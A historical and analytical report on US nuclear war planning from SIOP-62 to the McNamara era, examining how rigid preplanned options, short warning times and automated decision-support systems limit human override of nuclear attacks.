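# Rigid nuclear war plans, automated military responses and human override, 1960 to 2026

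## How a military plan can limit the people who command it

A nuclear war plan, written in peacetime, assigns weapons to targets and sets when each weapon should arrive. Military staffs group these assignments into attack options, each of which a leader can order as a unit. In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

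A president can order only the attacks that the military has prepared to carry out. To destroy only one air base, for example, a president needs crews who have instructions for that attack. If they have instructions only for a much larger attack, the president can order that one, order nothing, or wait while planners write a new plan. SIOP-62, the first comprehensive US nuclear war plan, was an extreme case because it gave a president few options between doing nothing and launching an attack meant to kill hundreds of millions of people.

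Writing about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Graham Allison argued more generally that governments act through large organisations with fixed routines, so leaders mostly choose among things those organisations already know how to do. The idea became standard in the study of foreign policy, though Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of his models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". It is safer to examine what each plan allowed and how long a change would have taken than to assume that routines always determine what leaders can do.

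### Why nuclear forces were preplanned

One reason a nuclear war plan can limit its commanders is that changing one strike can affect others. The United States still holds nearly four thousand nuclear weapons, and a large attack would send missiles and aircraft from many places towards targets that may lie close together. A warhead that explodes too near another, or too soon before it, can weaken the second one's effect. Planners call this fratricide, and the U.S. Air Force's *Planning Considerations* (2020) treats timing as a particular concern because of it. U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, plans down to the individual sortie. If one strike is removed or delayed, planners may have to check the strikes around it.

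Planners also have to decide how many weapons each target needs. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* gives the formula, which multiplies four probabilities: that a weapon works, that it survives an enemy strike before launch, that it gets through the defences, and that it does the required damage if it arrives. The product is called the "damage expectancy".

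Suppose that each of the four probabilities is 0.9. A single weapon then has a damage expectancy of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. If the guidance requires at least 0.9, two weapons whose failures are independent still fall short at about 0.88, so planners must assign three, which reach about 0.96. This seemingly technical standard triples the number of warheads on that target, perhaps years before any crisis and without the president ever seeing the calculation.

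Short warning times also limit the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that. To fire before the attack damaged its forces or command system, the United States would have to detect and assess the attack, get the president's decision and launch within that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, says that being able to strike as fast as possible after warning has been an enduring priority for war planners.

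The remaining reason is communications. Orders would travel through the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that inform and transmit nuclear decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, which have to work before, during and after an attack. The Department of Defense expects nuclear effects to disrupt some of the links for minutes or hours. A short message has the best chance of getting through, but it can be short only if its recipients already have the details. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), the launch order is reportedly about 150 characters long. It specifies a strike plan and a launch time, and includes the codes that authenticate it and unlock the weapons. Missile crews then enter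 the plan's number into their computers.

Preplanning has advantages for the person in charge. Staffs can study targets, estimate civilian deaths and take legal advice without time pressure. According to Air Force doctrine, prepared options also keep control centralised and shorten response time. Without them, a president might have to leave the details of an attack to whichever commanders could still communicate. The drawback is that planners have to imagine the crisis in advance.

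### Three points at which a person can intervene

Human override is the practical ability of an authorised person to change, refuse or stop a response. It can operate at three points. People can change the plan beforehand, choose one of its options or none during the crisis, or stop execution after the order has gone out. This division is this report's own, and the report uses it to assess every plan and machine that follows.

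Changing the plan is the slowest of these and has the widest reach. In the current US process, each new president keeps the existing guidance on nuclear employment or replaces it. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, summarised such guidance to Knight-Boyle as "If deterrence fails, I want you to do the following things." The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's principal military adviser, turn the guidance into more detailed instructions. Military planners then select targets, match weapons to them and build the options. A president's wishes therefore pass through several offices before a crew can carry them out, and whether the final options reflect those wishes depends largely on whether civilians can see how each office has interpreted them.

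In a crisis, the president starts from the prepared options in the "Black Book", which travels with the president. Jimmy Carter complained that its contents were too dense for a quick decision, and officials cut them down to a list that a former military aide compared to a diner's breakfast menu. The shorter list was easier to read in a hurry but gave the president less detail about each option.

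The president can reject every prepared option and ask for a new one. STRATCOM calls this adaptive planning, and people with experience of it told Knight-Boyle that planners can build an option with a few weapons relatively quickly. Planners could not produce a new attack with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives in the time a crisis allows. Even a small new option goes through a faster legal review at STRATCOM, the Joint Staff and the office of the secretary of defense.

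Experts disagree about how free a president would really be to wait. Submarines at sea might survive an attack, and bombers could leave their bases early, so a president could wait and still be able to retaliate. Winnefeld (2019), a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argues that an explicit option for delayed response would make everyone safer. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of prompt launch reply that the president can already delay and would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out Russian attack. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War. Both sides accept that waiting is lawful and physically possible, but they disagree about what a frightened president would do with ten minutes and a system that General Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, called "designed for speed and decisiveness".

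Stopping an attack is the weakest of the three. Land-based missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after crews receive the order, and submarines could be ready to fire in about 15. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight. A few refusals among the crews would also do little to prevent a launch. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch, even if the other six officers refuse.

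Stopping can also mean ending a nuclear war after the first strikes. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, listed "know when to stop" among the basic purposes of NC3, along with knowing when to shoot and whether an order is authentic. Ending a war requires working links to the surviving forces and some means of talking to the enemy, after explosions have begun to destroy both.

### An invented example

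A hypothetical country has a nuclear war plan with two options. Option A sends 40 missiles against military bases. Option B sends 400 against bases, ports and factories, many of them in cities. A satellite reports an attack that should land in 25 minutes. Carrying out a launch order takes five minutes, so the leader has to give it by minute 20 to launch the land-based missiles before the expected impact. The system has no procedure for cancelling an order.

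| Minute | Event | What the leader can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A satellite reports the launch | Nothing yet; officers are checking the report |
| 7 | The leader joins the emergency call | Listen and ask questions |
| 11 | The briefing ends | Order A, order B, or wait |
| 18 | The leader orders A | Nothing further about A |
| 23 | The missiles leave | Nothing; no one can recall them |
| 24 | Radar shows that the satellite was wrong | Try to warn the other side |

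In a hypothetical crisis, a leader has nine minutes to decide and asks to attack only the base from which the enemy seems to have fired. The planners say they need two hours to prepare that attack, so the leader chooses the smaller of the two available options, which launches 40 missiles when five would have been enough. An inquiry would find that the right person gave a lawful, properly authenticated order, and it would be correct to say that a human approved the attack, even though the one the leader wanted was not available in time.

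The leader could have even less choice in each of these ways without changing that finding, and the written record of the leader's approval would be the same. If a predecessor approved the plan and the leader took office last week, the leader has missed the chance to change it. If the planners had dropped option A to simplify the timing, the leader could only say yes or no to 400 missiles. If the briefing ended at minute 19, the leader would have one minute to answer.

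In this example, the leader could have had more choices or more time. A third, smaller option prepared the year before would have met the leader's request. A cancelling message would have allowed up to five minutes after the order to stop the launch, but the radar report came a minute too late for this to help. If the submarines could have safely waited, minute 20 would have mattered far less, and the leader could have waited for the radar report.

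### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear command systems must meet two competing demands. Weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never work otherwise, whether by accident or on an unauthorised order. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists this always/never rule among the US system's current requirements.

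A coded lock makes a warhead harder for a thief or rogue officer to use, but it also stops a loyal crew from firing if an enemy has cut the link that carries the code from headquarters. One way around this is predelegation, in which a president gives commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, explain that a commander who may have to act without any contact must already have everything needed to issue a valid order, and can therefore make an unauthorised order look valid to everyone further down the chain. Predelegation thus puts the ability to fire ahead of preventing unauthorised use, which then depends only on the commander's integrity. Arceneaux adds that giving lower commanders the ability to fire early in a crisis also endangers other states, because it makes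 the crisis less stable.

Feaver and Geers treat civilian control as a third demand, separate from reliability and security against accidents, which turns the dilemma into a "trilemma". The addition matters because a force could meet the first two demands even if officers, rather than elected leaders, decided how to use it.

The always/never rule also leaves out the quality of the decision. In the invented example, the leader gave a proper order and the weapons obeyed it, so the system met both halves of the rule even though it fired on a false alarm. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, wants modernisation to put more weight on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment" as well as accidents. Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a similar shift from older measures that guarded against unauthorised launches to current reform proposals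 that aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

Human override is in tension with the requirement that weapons always work when ordered. Any device that lets a president halt an attack after ordering it could also make a valid attack fail, and an enemy who learned how it worked might use it. A designer judged mainly on whether weapons fire when ordered therefore has a reason to leave it out.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

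Computers are used at several points in this process, and "automated" can refer to very different arrangements. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe a simple sequence in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. Sensors detect a possible launch. Decision-support systems combine the sensor data with intelligence reports into one picture and help commanders compare courses of action. Targeting systems use the results to update target lists and priorities. A decision-support system, in this sense, analyses or proposes but does not act.

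Military systems can be distinguished by what happens if the person in charge does nothing. If software only advises, nothing happens, because someone still has to give the order. An operator-supervised weapon fires unless the person watching it intervenes. A system that acts alone fires, and nobody is in a position to stop it. Pentagon policy counts both supervised and unsupervised weapons as autonomous if, once activated, they can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Cortino and Murphy also use the word for command and control that would execute operations with no human input.

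People can control a system that acts alone only through decisions they make in advance about its design, its limits and whether to switch it on. In that respect it resembles a war plan that offers no options and cannot be recalled. A supervising operator can still stop the system, but only while they can see what is happening and respond in time, which is impossible if they need eight seconds to understand the screen and the weapon fires in five.

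Advice can heavily influence a decision even when the leader still formally makes it. In the invented example, software might have put option A at the top of the list, or shown the satellite report but left out that radar had not yet confirmed it. With nine minutes to decide, the leader would have had little ability to check the ranking or the report. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment, makes the problem worse.

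But the same software could give the leader more options. The leader wanted a five-missile attack and could not have it because planners needed two hours to prepare it. A program that drafted the plan in two minutes would remove most of that delay. Lawyers would still have to review the draft, and the leader would still have to understand it, before minute 20.

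## The first integrated nuclear war plan, 1960 to 1961

About 300 people in Omaha, Nebraska, wrote SIOP-62 in four months. It came into force in April 1961, three months into John F. Kennedy's presidency, and replaced separate nuclear war plans that several American commanders had drawn up for their own forces.

### Why Eisenhower wanted one plan

Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that controlled long-range bombers and missiles, dominated American nuclear planning in the 1950s. But by the end of the decade fighter-bombers could carry megaton weapons, and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had their own targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), the text of a briefing for Kennedy, reports a March 1960 analysis which found that SAC planned to strike about half of the scheduled targets and the other commanders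 the rest, and that more than one commander often had an interest in the same target. The Joint Chiefs had tried to coordinate the plans through conferences and through centres in England and Hawaii. President Eisenhower's secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, complained that all this went on "without benefit of referee".

The Navy's new Polaris missile submarines added to the problem. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* for May 1960, Eisenhower expected Polaris to knock out Soviet defences for the bombers, so its crews would have to account for the bombers' positions and the wind when firing. He wanted the submarines in the overall plan. In a later talk with Gates, recorded in another *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Eisenhower suggested telling the chiefs that he would replace them all unless they produced an integrated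 plan within six months. Gates answered that only SAC was capable of writing it.

Eisenhower had already decided what kinds of target the plan should cover. In November 1958 he heard a briefing on a hypothetical attack that struck every city of more than 25,000 people and put 100 megatons on Moscow. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) recounts that he thought it would be wrong to go further and "require a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union". He asked for a study of whether military targets, cities and industry, or an "optimum mix" of both would deter best. The study, under Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey, favoured the mix, and Eisenhower approved it in February 1960. He also accepted a minimum of 75 percent assurance that a weapon would reach each release point. Gray's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President*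 records his warning to Eisenhower that existing forces and stockpiles could meet 75 percent, but 90 percent would take many more weapons.

In August 1960 Gates proposed that SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, direct a Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff drawn from all the services. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, argued against this in front of Eisenhower for two hours. Burke's own account, the State Department's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, describes Eisenhower as insisting "over and over again" on a single plan that people had to follow, though only for the first 24 hours of a war. Eisenhower let the staff start work in Omaha but put off his final decision until the services had checked the result.

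### How the Omaha staff built it

The staff began with more than 80,000 potential targets in a catalogue called the Bombing Encyclopedia and cut them to 3,729 installations. Many of these were so close together that one weapon could destroy several, so 1,060 aim points covered the whole list. This saved weapons, but if an airfield and a steelworks shared an aim point, nobody could order an attack on one without hitting the other.

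Planners ranked the targets using SAC's two points scales, one for military and government sites and one for cities and industry. Burke, in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, explains that the two scales did not fit together mathematically, so the staff made up a third, "omega points", by judgment. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, spent three days with the planners in November 1960. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, he reports that although they stressed how objective their computer calculations were, they then redid two very important parts of the work by judgment and so, in effect, did not use the machine results.

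The draft policy enclosed in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster* required a 90 percent probability of severe damage to nuclear forces and major government controls, and the same probability of severe damage to half the industrial floor space in major urban areas. The separate 75 percent delivery requirement was a minimum, and the staff went well above it. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) puts the average at 85 percent. Blackburn (1960), in *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*, a Navy memorandum written midway through the planning, found figures as high as 97 percent for some 200 aim points.

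Each extra weapon added less assurance than the one before. If each had an independent 60 percent chance of reaching its release point, two would give an 84 percent chance that at least one got there, which was above Eisenhower's minimum, but it would take four to raise that chance to 97 percent. Burke called this the flat part of the curve. The real odds were uncertain, especially for missiles. In May 1960 the chiefs had told Eisenhower that they had never fired a complete intercontinental missile, and the planners backed up each missile with a weapon on an aircraft.

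The staff assigned weapons in the order in which they would arrive, starting with ballistic missiles, then forces at forward bases, then forces from the United States. The alert force, whose crews were always ready to go, received the most important targets. The follow-on force, which needed time to prepare, received the same targets to raise the odds of destroying them, along with less important ones. Because a Soviet attack might destroy some bases, planners also aimed different types of weapons from different places at a single target.

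The bombers' routes made the strikes more dependent on one another. The first weapons would hit air defences at the edge of Soviet-controlled territory. Later aircraft would fly through the gap and bomb deeper defences along the way, a principle the briefing for Kennedy called "bomb as you go". The main purpose of striking a radar station could therefore be to protect bomber crews who would later pass it on their way to other targets.

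Blouin and Ingelido (1960) circulated the staff's ground rules in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. Under these rules, every launch followed a schedule counted from one moment, "E-hour". Aircraft carried spare fuel so that crews could speed up or slow down at a common line and keep clear of one another's explosions. Each sortie had its own sheet of timings, and Burr (2007) suggests in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that the plan was essentially a stack of these sheets.

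If planners removed the attack on a border radar, for example, they might have to reroute the bombers following it, recalculate their fuel and change their arrival times, which could bring them too close to other explosions. SAC's history describes the same kind of dependence in how planners targeted single sorties for the following year's plan. If an aircraft had too little chance of reaching its aim point, and a better route did not help, planners had to assign a different aircraft to that aim point and give the original aircraft a new one.

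### The size of the attack

The September 1961 briefing describes the plan's forces. In June 1961, the Joint Chiefs had sent estimates of deaths to the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara. The National Security Archive published these estimates on its blog, Unredacted.

| | Alert force | Full force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and missiles | 1,004 | 2,244 | Joint Chiefs of Staff, September 1961 |
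| Nuclear weapons | 1,685 | 3,267 | Joint Chiefs of Staff, September 1961 |
| Cities on the target list | 199 | 295 | Unredacted, June 1961 estimates |
| Soviet deaths | 37 percent, about 80 million | 54 percent, or 108 million | Unredacted, June 1961 estimates |
| Chinese deaths | No figure | 16 percent, about 104 million | Unredacted, June 1961 estimates |
| Polish deaths | No figure | About 2.6 million | Unredacted, June 1961 estimates |

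The alert force could launch on 15 minutes' warning. The full force needed at least 14 hours to prepare, so the right-hand column applies to a war with long warning or one that the United States began. The Soviet figure in that column contains an error somewhere, since 54 percent of the 217 million people in the estimate would be 117 million. Poland was on the list because it had Soviet air defences.

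The estimates probably leave out a large share of the deaths. Kaysen (1961), an economist on the White House staff, gives the same two percentages for the Soviet Union in the memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, and adds that they cover only the first 72 hours. They therefore exclude people who would die later of radiation, untreated injuries or hunger. In Kaysen's breakdown, the alert force alone would kill 55 percent of Soviet city dwellers and destroy 75 percent of the country's buildings, measured by floor space. The rest of the force, with more than half of all the weapons, would raise the share of buildings destroyed to 82 percent.

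Other documents have slightly different totals, partly because the staff kept amending the plan. The official history of SIOP-62 lists 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union, and White House papers from September 1961 list 1,077. Kaysen counted nearly 900 vehicles in the alert force and about 2,300 in the full force.

### The September 1961 briefing

Kennedy's briefing on the plan is dated 13 September 1961, during the crisis over Western access to Berlin. The political scientist Scott Sagan published the text in 1987 without its charts, which government censors had removed.

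By one count, SIOP-62 had 14 options. Option 1 launched the alert force at once. Options 2 to 13 allowed for preparation times of up to 14 hours. Under option 7, six hours of preparation would have made 1,658 aircraft and missiles ready. Option 14 launched the whole force. Each option had its own timetable, because a larger force needed different launch times to keep its aircraft apart. All 14 used the same target list, and the extra weapons in a larger force would have hit targets further down the list or hit the same ones again. The history of SIOP-62 lists 16 options, the last allowing 28 hours of preparation, but those also differed only in warning time. Strategic Air Command's historians noted that "option" had "an entirely different meaning" in the next plan, where it referred to a choice of targets.

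The president would have authorized an attack and said what to withhold. The Joint Chiefs, not the president, would then have set E-hour and chosen the option that fitted the forces ready at the time. The plan could also be used for a pre-emptive attack, for which the missiles had alternative targets.

The plan allowed Kennedy to withhold strikes on any or all of the "satellites", the Soviet Union's communist allies, except for strikes on their defences, which bombers still had to get past. To spare a satellite entirely, he would have had to tell the commanders far enough ahead of E-hour for them to change their plans. In January 1962 he asked the chiefs for details of what the attack would do to Poland. The briefing mentioned no built-in option to withhold strikes on China, which the full force would have struck even if the war had begun over Berlin. It did say that the chiefs could order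 the forces to leave out any category of target, such as cities, in any area, because they kept control of the forces.

The briefing then advised against using that power. The staff had designed the plan "for execution as a whole", and there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework" after the order to execute. Most of the weapons might not survive if they were held back for later use. The Soviets probably could not tell an attack on military targets alone from a total one, because about 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, many were near cities, and fallout would spread from all of them. Many millions of people would die either way, so limiting the attack had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

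These points are partly persuasive against the change the briefing considered, which was to run SIOP-62 without the cities, but they do not show that every limited attack was futile. An attack on 800 military aim points would look like total war because of its size, which resulted from the target list and assurance levels the planners had chosen. Kaysen had sketched a much smaller first strike a week earlier. The briefing also argued that hitting military targets harder would do little to protect the United States, and the chiefs' own figures support this. In June, the chiefs had estimated that a pre-emptive attack would severely damage 42 percent of Soviet strategic attack forces.

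Only aircraft could be recalled, and only for a few hours. Under "positive control", bombers could take off and fly to a line about six hours from their bases, but needed a further order to go beyond it. Kaysen calculated that if a recall came as the alert force reached the line, another 22 percent of the full force would already have taken off, and each aircraft would need about eight hours on the ground before it could leave again. The aircraft still at their bases could not properly replace the recalled bombers, because their targets had been chosen on the assumption that the alert force had already struck. A recall would therefore have left the country weaker for several hours, just after it had thought itself under attack. Kaysen feared that this would make leaders resist treating any alarm as false once the bombers were in the air.

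### Objections and replies

Burke predicted much of this before the staff had begun work. He accepted a single plan and a common list of targets, but he wanted to give each commander a task and let them decide the routes and timings. The day after seeing Eisenhower, he told the secretary of the Navy that carriers and other forces in the plan would have to arrange everything else they did around it, and that "if the plans are rigid, then all of your plans are rigid" (transcript in National Security Archive, *Admiral Burke's Conversation with Secretary Franke*, 1960). He also expected a much bigger target list than Gates did. Gates told Eisenhower that everybody except Burke agreed with the proposal, but according to Burke, General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, also disagreed.

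Burke also worried that nobody outside Omaha would be able to check the plan. Gates intended the Joint Chiefs to review it there in three days, but Burke thought he could not do it alone in three months. When the chiefs and commanders met Power on 1 and 2 December 1960, they approved SIOP-62 based on his presentation, without having studied the plan and before the target list was available. Burke reported "great pressure to approve", but he and all the commanders supported approval because the plan was better than its predecessors and they expected to correct the next one.

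Kistiakowsky also advised Eisenhower to put SIOP-62 into effect and review the instructions behind it. He considered it the best plan that the staff could have written under those instructions. According to SAC's history, he thought the damage criteria might lead to overkill, and he questioned sending the follow-on force in the initial strike when the alert force would already do such extensive damage.

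In early 1961 the Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific all complained that the plan would cause excessive destruction and civilian deaths. The planners counted damage from blast but left out fire and radiation, so they assigned more or larger weapons than were needed. As an example, Blackburn had said that by the staff's criteria it would take 300 to 500 kilotons to do the damage that about 20 kilotons had done at Hiroshima. The Atlantic commander's representative in Omaha asked for the smallest target list that would meet the policy, and for a reserve force.

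Another complaint concerned fallout on friendly countries, and sources conflict on whether it would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits. Blackburn wrote that planners had generally ignored those limits "in the name of military necessity". According to the official history of SIOP-62, cited by Burr, radiation would have exceeded them. According to SAC's later history, the plan stayed within them because many weapons would explode in the air instead of on the ground, but the calculation assumed one weapon at each aim point. Many aim points were due to receive several, so actual fallout could have been well above the limits even if the calculated fallout was within them.

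Power agreed that the staff should revise some of its planning factors, but he considered the existing guidance good enough for the next plan and offered to use it if no new instructions came by August 1961. When McNamara's office asked about wider choices, Power and the other commanders replied that some flexibility already existed and that plans should not demand more than the forces could do. They argued that until bombers and missiles could survive a first strike, holding back a large part of them risked losing them. They also said the forces could not yet avoid Soviet cities in an attack.

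### What made the plan rigid

Computation was a limit, but the staff could have done more with the machines and people it had. When the Joint Chiefs asked for five options that differed by target, a permanent staff of 186, working long days, produced them in about eight months. SIOP-62, whose instructions had not asked for such a choice, took four months. The slow pace mattered for a new president as well as in a crisis. Kennedy took office seven weeks after the Omaha meeting, but the plan that reflected his administration's wishes did not take effect until August 1962.

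The need for coordination explains more of the plan's rigidity. Eisenhower wanted the services to stop duplicating one another's strikes and endangering one another's crews, and a shared timetable achieved that. Burke's looser arrangement would have left commanders freer to adapt but brought back some of the old confusion. Some dependence between strikes was unavoidable while most of the weapons were carried by bombers that had to fight their way through air defences. But this dependence grew with the number of strikes, which the high assurance levels multiplied.

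Secrecy protected the choices behind the plan from people who might have questioned them, though it did not tie any strike to another. Power ordered war games of SIOP-62 in December 1960. In August 1961 he received the results of a separate Navy game and objected that civilian organisations had taken part and might have compromised the plan. He stopped his own staff's hand-played games and had the information from them destroyed. The Joint Chiefs later barred civilian contractors from games of current plans. Power's staff did finish a computer study of how many American forces an enemy attack would destroy before launch.

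Service interests favoured a large plan. By Blackburn's count, the Omaha staff had 146 members from the Air Force, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marines, and Air Force officers headed every division. More targets and higher assurance justified more bombers and missiles. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy from 1962, said in 1980 that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". But Johnson and Burke, both admirals, had a stake in the dispute. Burke feared that SAC would squeeze out the carriers and waste Polaris on minor targets. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1960), Gates tells Burke that the joint staff would save the Navy from something worse, a single strategic command that took over its nuclear forces.

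Many officers also believed that flexibility would weaken the attack. An aide's summary of Kaysen's memorandum, the National Security Archive's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), called SIOP-62 "a rigid, all-purpose plan" and attributed its rigidity to the military's assumptions about war. The military expected that the Soviets would attack cities whatever the United States did, and that some of their weapons would always get through. It defined winning as ending up better off than the Soviet Union, however great the losses. It also believed that alternative plans might leave surviving crews unsure what to attack after headquarters was destroyed, and that the threat would deter the Soviets less if they learned of such plans.

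The fear about headquarters was well founded. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, Power's deputy until January 1962, doubted that communications would survive a nuclear attack, and a crew cut off from its commanders needs one clear set of instructions. That reasoning applies to a surprise attack, but most of the 14 options were for wars in which the United States had hours of warning and working communications. The crews would have flown against the same list of targets in those wars too.

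## Civilian attempts to change the plan, 1961 to 1968

Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in January 1961 and started looking for alternatives to SIOP-62 before it came into force. By the time he left in 1968, a president could choose among five attack options aimed at different kinds of target, and could leave out whole countries. But even the smallest of the five called for about 1,750 nuclear weapons in 1969.

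### What McNamara's staff wanted

Much of the thinking came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the Air Force. William Kaufmann, a RAND analyst, advised McNamara, and Henry Rowen and Daniel Ellsberg worked in the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs. They favoured a strategy called controlled response. In a nuclear war, the United States would first attack Soviet nuclear forces, which was known as counterforce, and avoid cities. It would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy the cities later. Soviet leaders would then have a reason to spare American cities and accept terms, because they could still lose their own cities.

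According to Burr, Ellsberg drafted the request that Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, sent to the Joint Chiefs in May 1961. Strategic Air Command's historians record that McNamara and Gilpatric asked for options to keep a reserve out of the first attack, to avoid cities and government centres, and to leave out one or more communist countries. Planners would have to separate targets that SIOP-62 had combined in one list, so that an order to strike an airfield would not also send crews to bomb a city. Sparing government centres mattered because a war could hardly end by agreement if nobody on the other side could order a stop.

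McNamara had less patience for a general argument about strategy. *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy* includes Kaysen's note of a telephone call with Rowen in July 1961. McNamara had just set aside a new draft statement of national security policy because he expected it to cause six to eight weeks of arguing inside the Pentagon. Rowen urged Kaysen to take the question of nuclear war directly to Kennedy. The draft promised that by 1 November a president would be able to attack Soviet military forces while limiting harm to civilians. Kennedy did not have that option until SIOP-63 took effect, nine months after that date.

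### The chiefs' case against many options

The Joint Chiefs objected in June. Their chairman, Lemnitzer (1961), argued in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* that many options would add to the confusion after a surprise attack and make success less likely. He wrote that a plan "must not exceed the capacity of man for its execution".

He also pointed out that a limited response depends on guessing what the enemy intends. An officer who sees a few missiles coming cannot know whether they are the whole attack or the start of a larger one, and the United States could lose its chance to act by waiting to find out. Controlled response would also work only if the Soviet Union, and allies with their own nuclear weapons, adopted a similar policy. And if the United States announced that it planned to pause for negotiations, the threat of retaliation might deter less.

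Lemnitzer also repeated the commanders' warnings that a reserve might not survive a first strike and that American forces could not yet avoid Soviet cities.

The point about vulnerable reserves was strong in 1961 but weakened as the United States deployed missiles in submarines and underground silos. The worry about complexity was also reasonable, because SIOP-63 included 1,712 aircraft and planners had to give the same aircraft different targets under different options. McNamara's staff had no convincing answer about Soviet behaviour. Strategic Air Command's historians noted that nobody knew whether Soviet leaders would accept the reasoning, although McNamara believed that doing so was in their interest.

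A paper written for the chiefs in August 1961 criticised the civilians' draft policy for overemphasising control and the avoidance of casualties, and warned that too much inhibition could make the "will to win" disappear. Yet in the same month the chiefs agreed that the next plan should allow a president to withhold attacks on China, the Soviet satellite states and government centres. They disagreed among themselves about another part of the guidance, but censors have removed the passage describing it.

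### Kaysen's alternative for Berlin

Kaysen wrote his memorandum on SIOP-62 on 5 September 1961, three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. If the Soviet Union blocked access to West Berlin, the United States planned to send ground forces of increasing size. Kaysen asked what would happen if Soviet troops defeated them. The only nuclear plan would kill more than a third of the Soviet population, and he doubted that a president would order it over the defeat of three divisions. An attack of that size would also give the Soviet Union warning, and its surviving weapons would probably hit American and European cities. SIOP-62 kept no weapons in reserve to threaten further destruction.

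He proposed planning for a small surprise attack on the forces that could reach the United States. The full text, published by the National Security Archive, includes this calculation:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Aim points at home bases of long-range bombers | 46 |
| Aim points at bases where those bombers would stop on the way | 26 |
| Aim points at intercontinental missile sites | 16 |
| Total | 88 |
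| Left after postponing the 26 staging bases for an hour | 62 |
| Bombers needed if 21 of them each hit two neighbouring targets | 41 |
| Bombers sent, allowing for a loss of 25 percent | 55 |

The bombers would cross the border at many points and at low altitude. A July 1961 intelligence estimate had found that Soviet air defences lost most of their effectiveness below about 1,000 feet. All 41 crews would drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of each other. If the weapons exploded in the air and none went badly astray, Kaysen expected fewer than a million Soviet deaths, and probably not much more than 500,000.

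That estimate covered only the first raid. Kaysen called the 25 percent loss rate arbitrary, and it did not include aircraft shot down. He acknowledged that there might be more missile sites than he had counted, that Soviet bombers might have moved to other airfields or already be in the air, and that missile submarines might be at sea. He left the shorter-range missiles aimed at Western Europe to be dealt with by later raids or by a threat to attack Soviet cities.

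The allowance for losses has another weakness. Sending 55 bombers makes up for the average number lost, but the losses would not be limited to the spare aircraft. If 14 of the 41 routes get a second bomber, and each crew has fixed targets and an independent 75 percent chance of success, an average of seven or eight routes would fail completely. Sending two bombers on every route would reduce this average to between two and three, but would take 82 aircraft and make detection more likely.

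The attack might also have been too slow. Later that month Lemnitzer told Kennedy that the Soviet Union could launch its missiles in five to ten minutes if they were fuelled and their crews were on alert, but would need up to three hours from routine standby. Kaysen's draft instructions told planners to assume that both sides were on high alert. The Soviet Union could therefore have launched some missiles during the 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last. Kaysen himself estimated that a few megatons on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, because so many lived in New York and Chicago.

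Kaysen replied to such doubts that the alternative might be SIOP-62. He asked for detailed studies and exercises to find out whether the raid could work. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, gave the president a summary on 19 September. The same day, Taylor passed on questions for General Power in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. One was about the claim that removing planned targets would cause "dangerous confusion".

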